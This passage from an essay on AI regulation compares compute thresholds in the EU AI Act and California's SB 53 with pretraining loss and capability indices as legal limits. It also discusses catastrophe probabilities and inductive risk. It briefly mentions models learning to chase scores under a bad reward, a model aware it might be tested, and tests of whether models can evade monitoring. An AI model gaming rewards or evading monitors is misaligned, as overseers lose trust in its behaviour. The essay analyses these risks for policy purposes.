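California may take back some of these decisions. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards and require independent testing during and after training. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its own successors. One of the four outside advisers was Alondra Nelson, who had asked with Seth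 Lazar on whose terms AI safety would proceed. The proposals address part of the critics' complaint and the extrapolators' wish for early action, but the legislature has not yet made them law.

### Counting operations

Legislators have mostly chosen a simpler number, the amount of computation used in training. For an ordinary language model, a good approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European limit and below the Californian one.

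| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What it triggers | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | A published report for each new model, and heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models below the limit | The Commission can still designate them | Not covered |
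| Who can change the limit | The Commission | The legislature |

The European limit was meant to cover the most advanced models of late 2023, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The American figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set a reporting requirement for models larger than any then known. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the number, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures, gives the same limit for New York's RAISE Act.

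Computation has practical advantages as a legal test. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the officials who review SB 53's definitions to prefer ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A count of operations meets all three criteria fairly well. It also gives every official the same answer, which Porter found matters most to officials whose judgment outsiders distrust.

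A high limit also spares small companies. At 40 percent of its top speed, an Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations take 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. To avoid burdening startups, the legislature also added a revenue test of $100 million, which it later raised to $500 million, according to two California Assembly committee analyses.

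The number of operations was only a proxy for a model's ability, and the relation between the two changes. As companies spend more, more models cross a fixed limit, a possibility that the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), anticipated. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a company build an equally capable model with less computation.

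### What Anthropic disclosed

In the December 2026 article that published Anthropic's loss curve, Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many had used considerably fewer. Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

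This is a serious problem for California's limit. SB 53 requires a report only for a model above it, so the law would not require one for most of the year's Claude models, although Anthropic can publish them anyway. The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because "most" does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the limit, as the forecaster Vladimir Nesov points out in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). If even one did, Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" under the law. The European limit may also cover more of these models, since a model can be well below 10²⁶ and still above 10²⁵.

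Lowering the limit would help for a while. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has asked since June for a limit of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. But if better algorithms triple efficiency every year, as Epoch AI estimated, then 10²⁶ operations in December 2026 achieve what about 3 × 10²⁷ would have achieved in October 2023. To keep the limit at the same level of ability, legislators would have had to cut it from 10²⁶ to about 3 × 10²⁴. A run of that size costs under $5 million on the assumptions above, so a limit that tracked a fixed level of ability would cover many startups and some universities as well as the few richest companies.

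The disclosure also worries people who want countries to agree on limits to AI and enforce them by monitoring large data centres. backslashN fears that amounts of computation too small for inspectors to notice may already be enough to build dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation dangerous abilities require, and guesses that the strongest models still need 10²⁶ operations or more.

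Computation still matters to AI companies, however. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A $140 million training run would be about 1.4 percent of that. Much of the rest goes on experiments, making training data and serving customers, so a regulator could learn more from a company's total spending on computation than from its final training run.

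### Loss, or a capability index?

Kaplan was replying to Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's loss figures and proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to go below a given loss until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit for three reasons, which 机器之心 sets out in detail.

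Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a policy that limits models by their loss could stop the wrong one. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 on OpenAI's code, and o3 had a higher loss of 0.902, yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index and GPT-4.5 only 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

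Companies could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how they end a training run, because customers don't pay for low loss. To get a worse score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the test, and an auditor is more likely to catch that.

Finally, a limit on pretraining might push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic ran an automated check for misbehaviour on four related models, with lower scores being better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan accepts that this is weak evidence for the view, because Fable was also the model most aware that it might be taking a test.

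Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release. Anthropic would also consider a waiting period before using a new model for its own research.

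| Measure | Can a company know it before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Yes, roughly | Partly, from chips and electricity | Better algorithms do more with the same amount |
| Pretraining loss | It can forecast it | Only with access to the base model | It misses reinforcement learning |
| Capability index | No | Yes, if they can run the model | It depends on the choice of benchmarks |
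| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, from the accounts | It doesn't measure the model at all |

An index is closest to what legislators care about, but it fails California's first criterion and is open to the same disputes about what benchmarks measure. Whoever picks the benchmarks could move a model across a legal limit without changing the model. Larsen and colleagues, who want AI development to slow down, think a limit on loss would be good, but not as good as other proposals, and would use it as part of a larger scheme.

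Here, too, companies are proposing the measures by which others would judge them. That deserves suspicion, although a shared limit on Anthropic's own index might well have bound Anthropic first, since its Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one. The larger problem is that outsiders have these figures only because two companies decided to publish them, and either could stop.

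### Probabilities of catastrophe

Governments can't learn from a capability score how likely a disaster is, so some people add an estimated probability. Kapoor and Narayanan objected to this in a 2024 essay, "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy". Car insurers can count past accidents, but nobody has a set of past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, or a tested theory from which to calculate the risk. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and they think a number makes that judgment look more precise than it is.

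In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38 percent. It is hard to tell from forecasters' records who is right about rare events. Suppose one person gives each of many unrelated dangers a 1 percent chance and another gives each 0.01 percent. Even if none of the dangers occurred, it would take about 230 of them for the record to favour the second person's estimates by ten to one.

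Kapoor and Narayanan also argue on political grounds that a government restricting people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that someone else's hunch about extinction doesn't meet that requirement.

Their opponents can reply that a government which does nothing is also relying on a probability, without stating it. And officials often need to know only whether the risk is above some level. Suppose a testing rule costs $1 billion a year and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. The rule is worth having if the yearly chance of disaster is above 0.1 percent. A complete halt that costs $500 billion a year and halves the chance is worth it only if the yearly chance is above 10 percent. Two officials who put the yearly risk at 0.5 and 5 percent should both accept the testing rule and reject the halt, even though their estimates differ tenfold.

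This reply works much less well for extinction. People disagree about how much weight to give a loss that large, and if the weight is great enough, even a tiny probability can justify any policy. The estimate that a rule cuts the risk by a tenth is also a guess. Kapoor and Narayanan favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, so the two sides disagree more about a halt than about cheap precautions.

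### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers call the underlying problem inductive risk. Someone deciding whether to accept a claim could be wrong either way, so how much evidence they should demand depends on how bad each mistake would be. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner compared a claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison with a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People rightly want much stronger evidence for the claim about the drug.

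Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed warning, and p the probability that the danger is real. Acting is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M)

Two readers can agree on every point of METR's chart, and on a 30 percent chance of serious harm without a new law, and still disagree about whether to pass the law. One might think a missed warning would be nine times as bad as a needless law, and so support the law because the chance of harm is above 10 percent. The other might think a needless law would do as much damage as a missed warning, by protecting the largest companies from competitors, and so oppose the law unless the chance of harm were above 50 percent. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts.

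Better measurements would end this disagreement only if they moved the shared estimate below 10 percent or above 50 percent. If the estimate stays between those figures, the two readers have to argue about the costs.

By the same reasoning, people facing different decisions can reasonably read the same uncertain number differently. An official who fears a missed warning should take the upper end of METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 seriously, while a manager deciding whether to rely on the model should pay more attention to the lower end, or to the model's much shorter 80% horizon.

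The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. METR does something like this when it publishes an interval. But its staff still have to choose the tasks, decide what counts as a pass, and judge when the result is sound enough to publish, and a different view of how serious an error would be could change those choices.

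When critics ask who makes a number, they can ask more precisely how much evidence of danger that person requires. A company loses money from a false alarm, while much of the harm from a missed warning falls on other people, so even its honest staff may ask for too much evidence. Someone who has spent a career trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may ask for too little. Checking their arithmetic won't reveal either bias, because both can calculate correctly and still set the wrong standard of proof.
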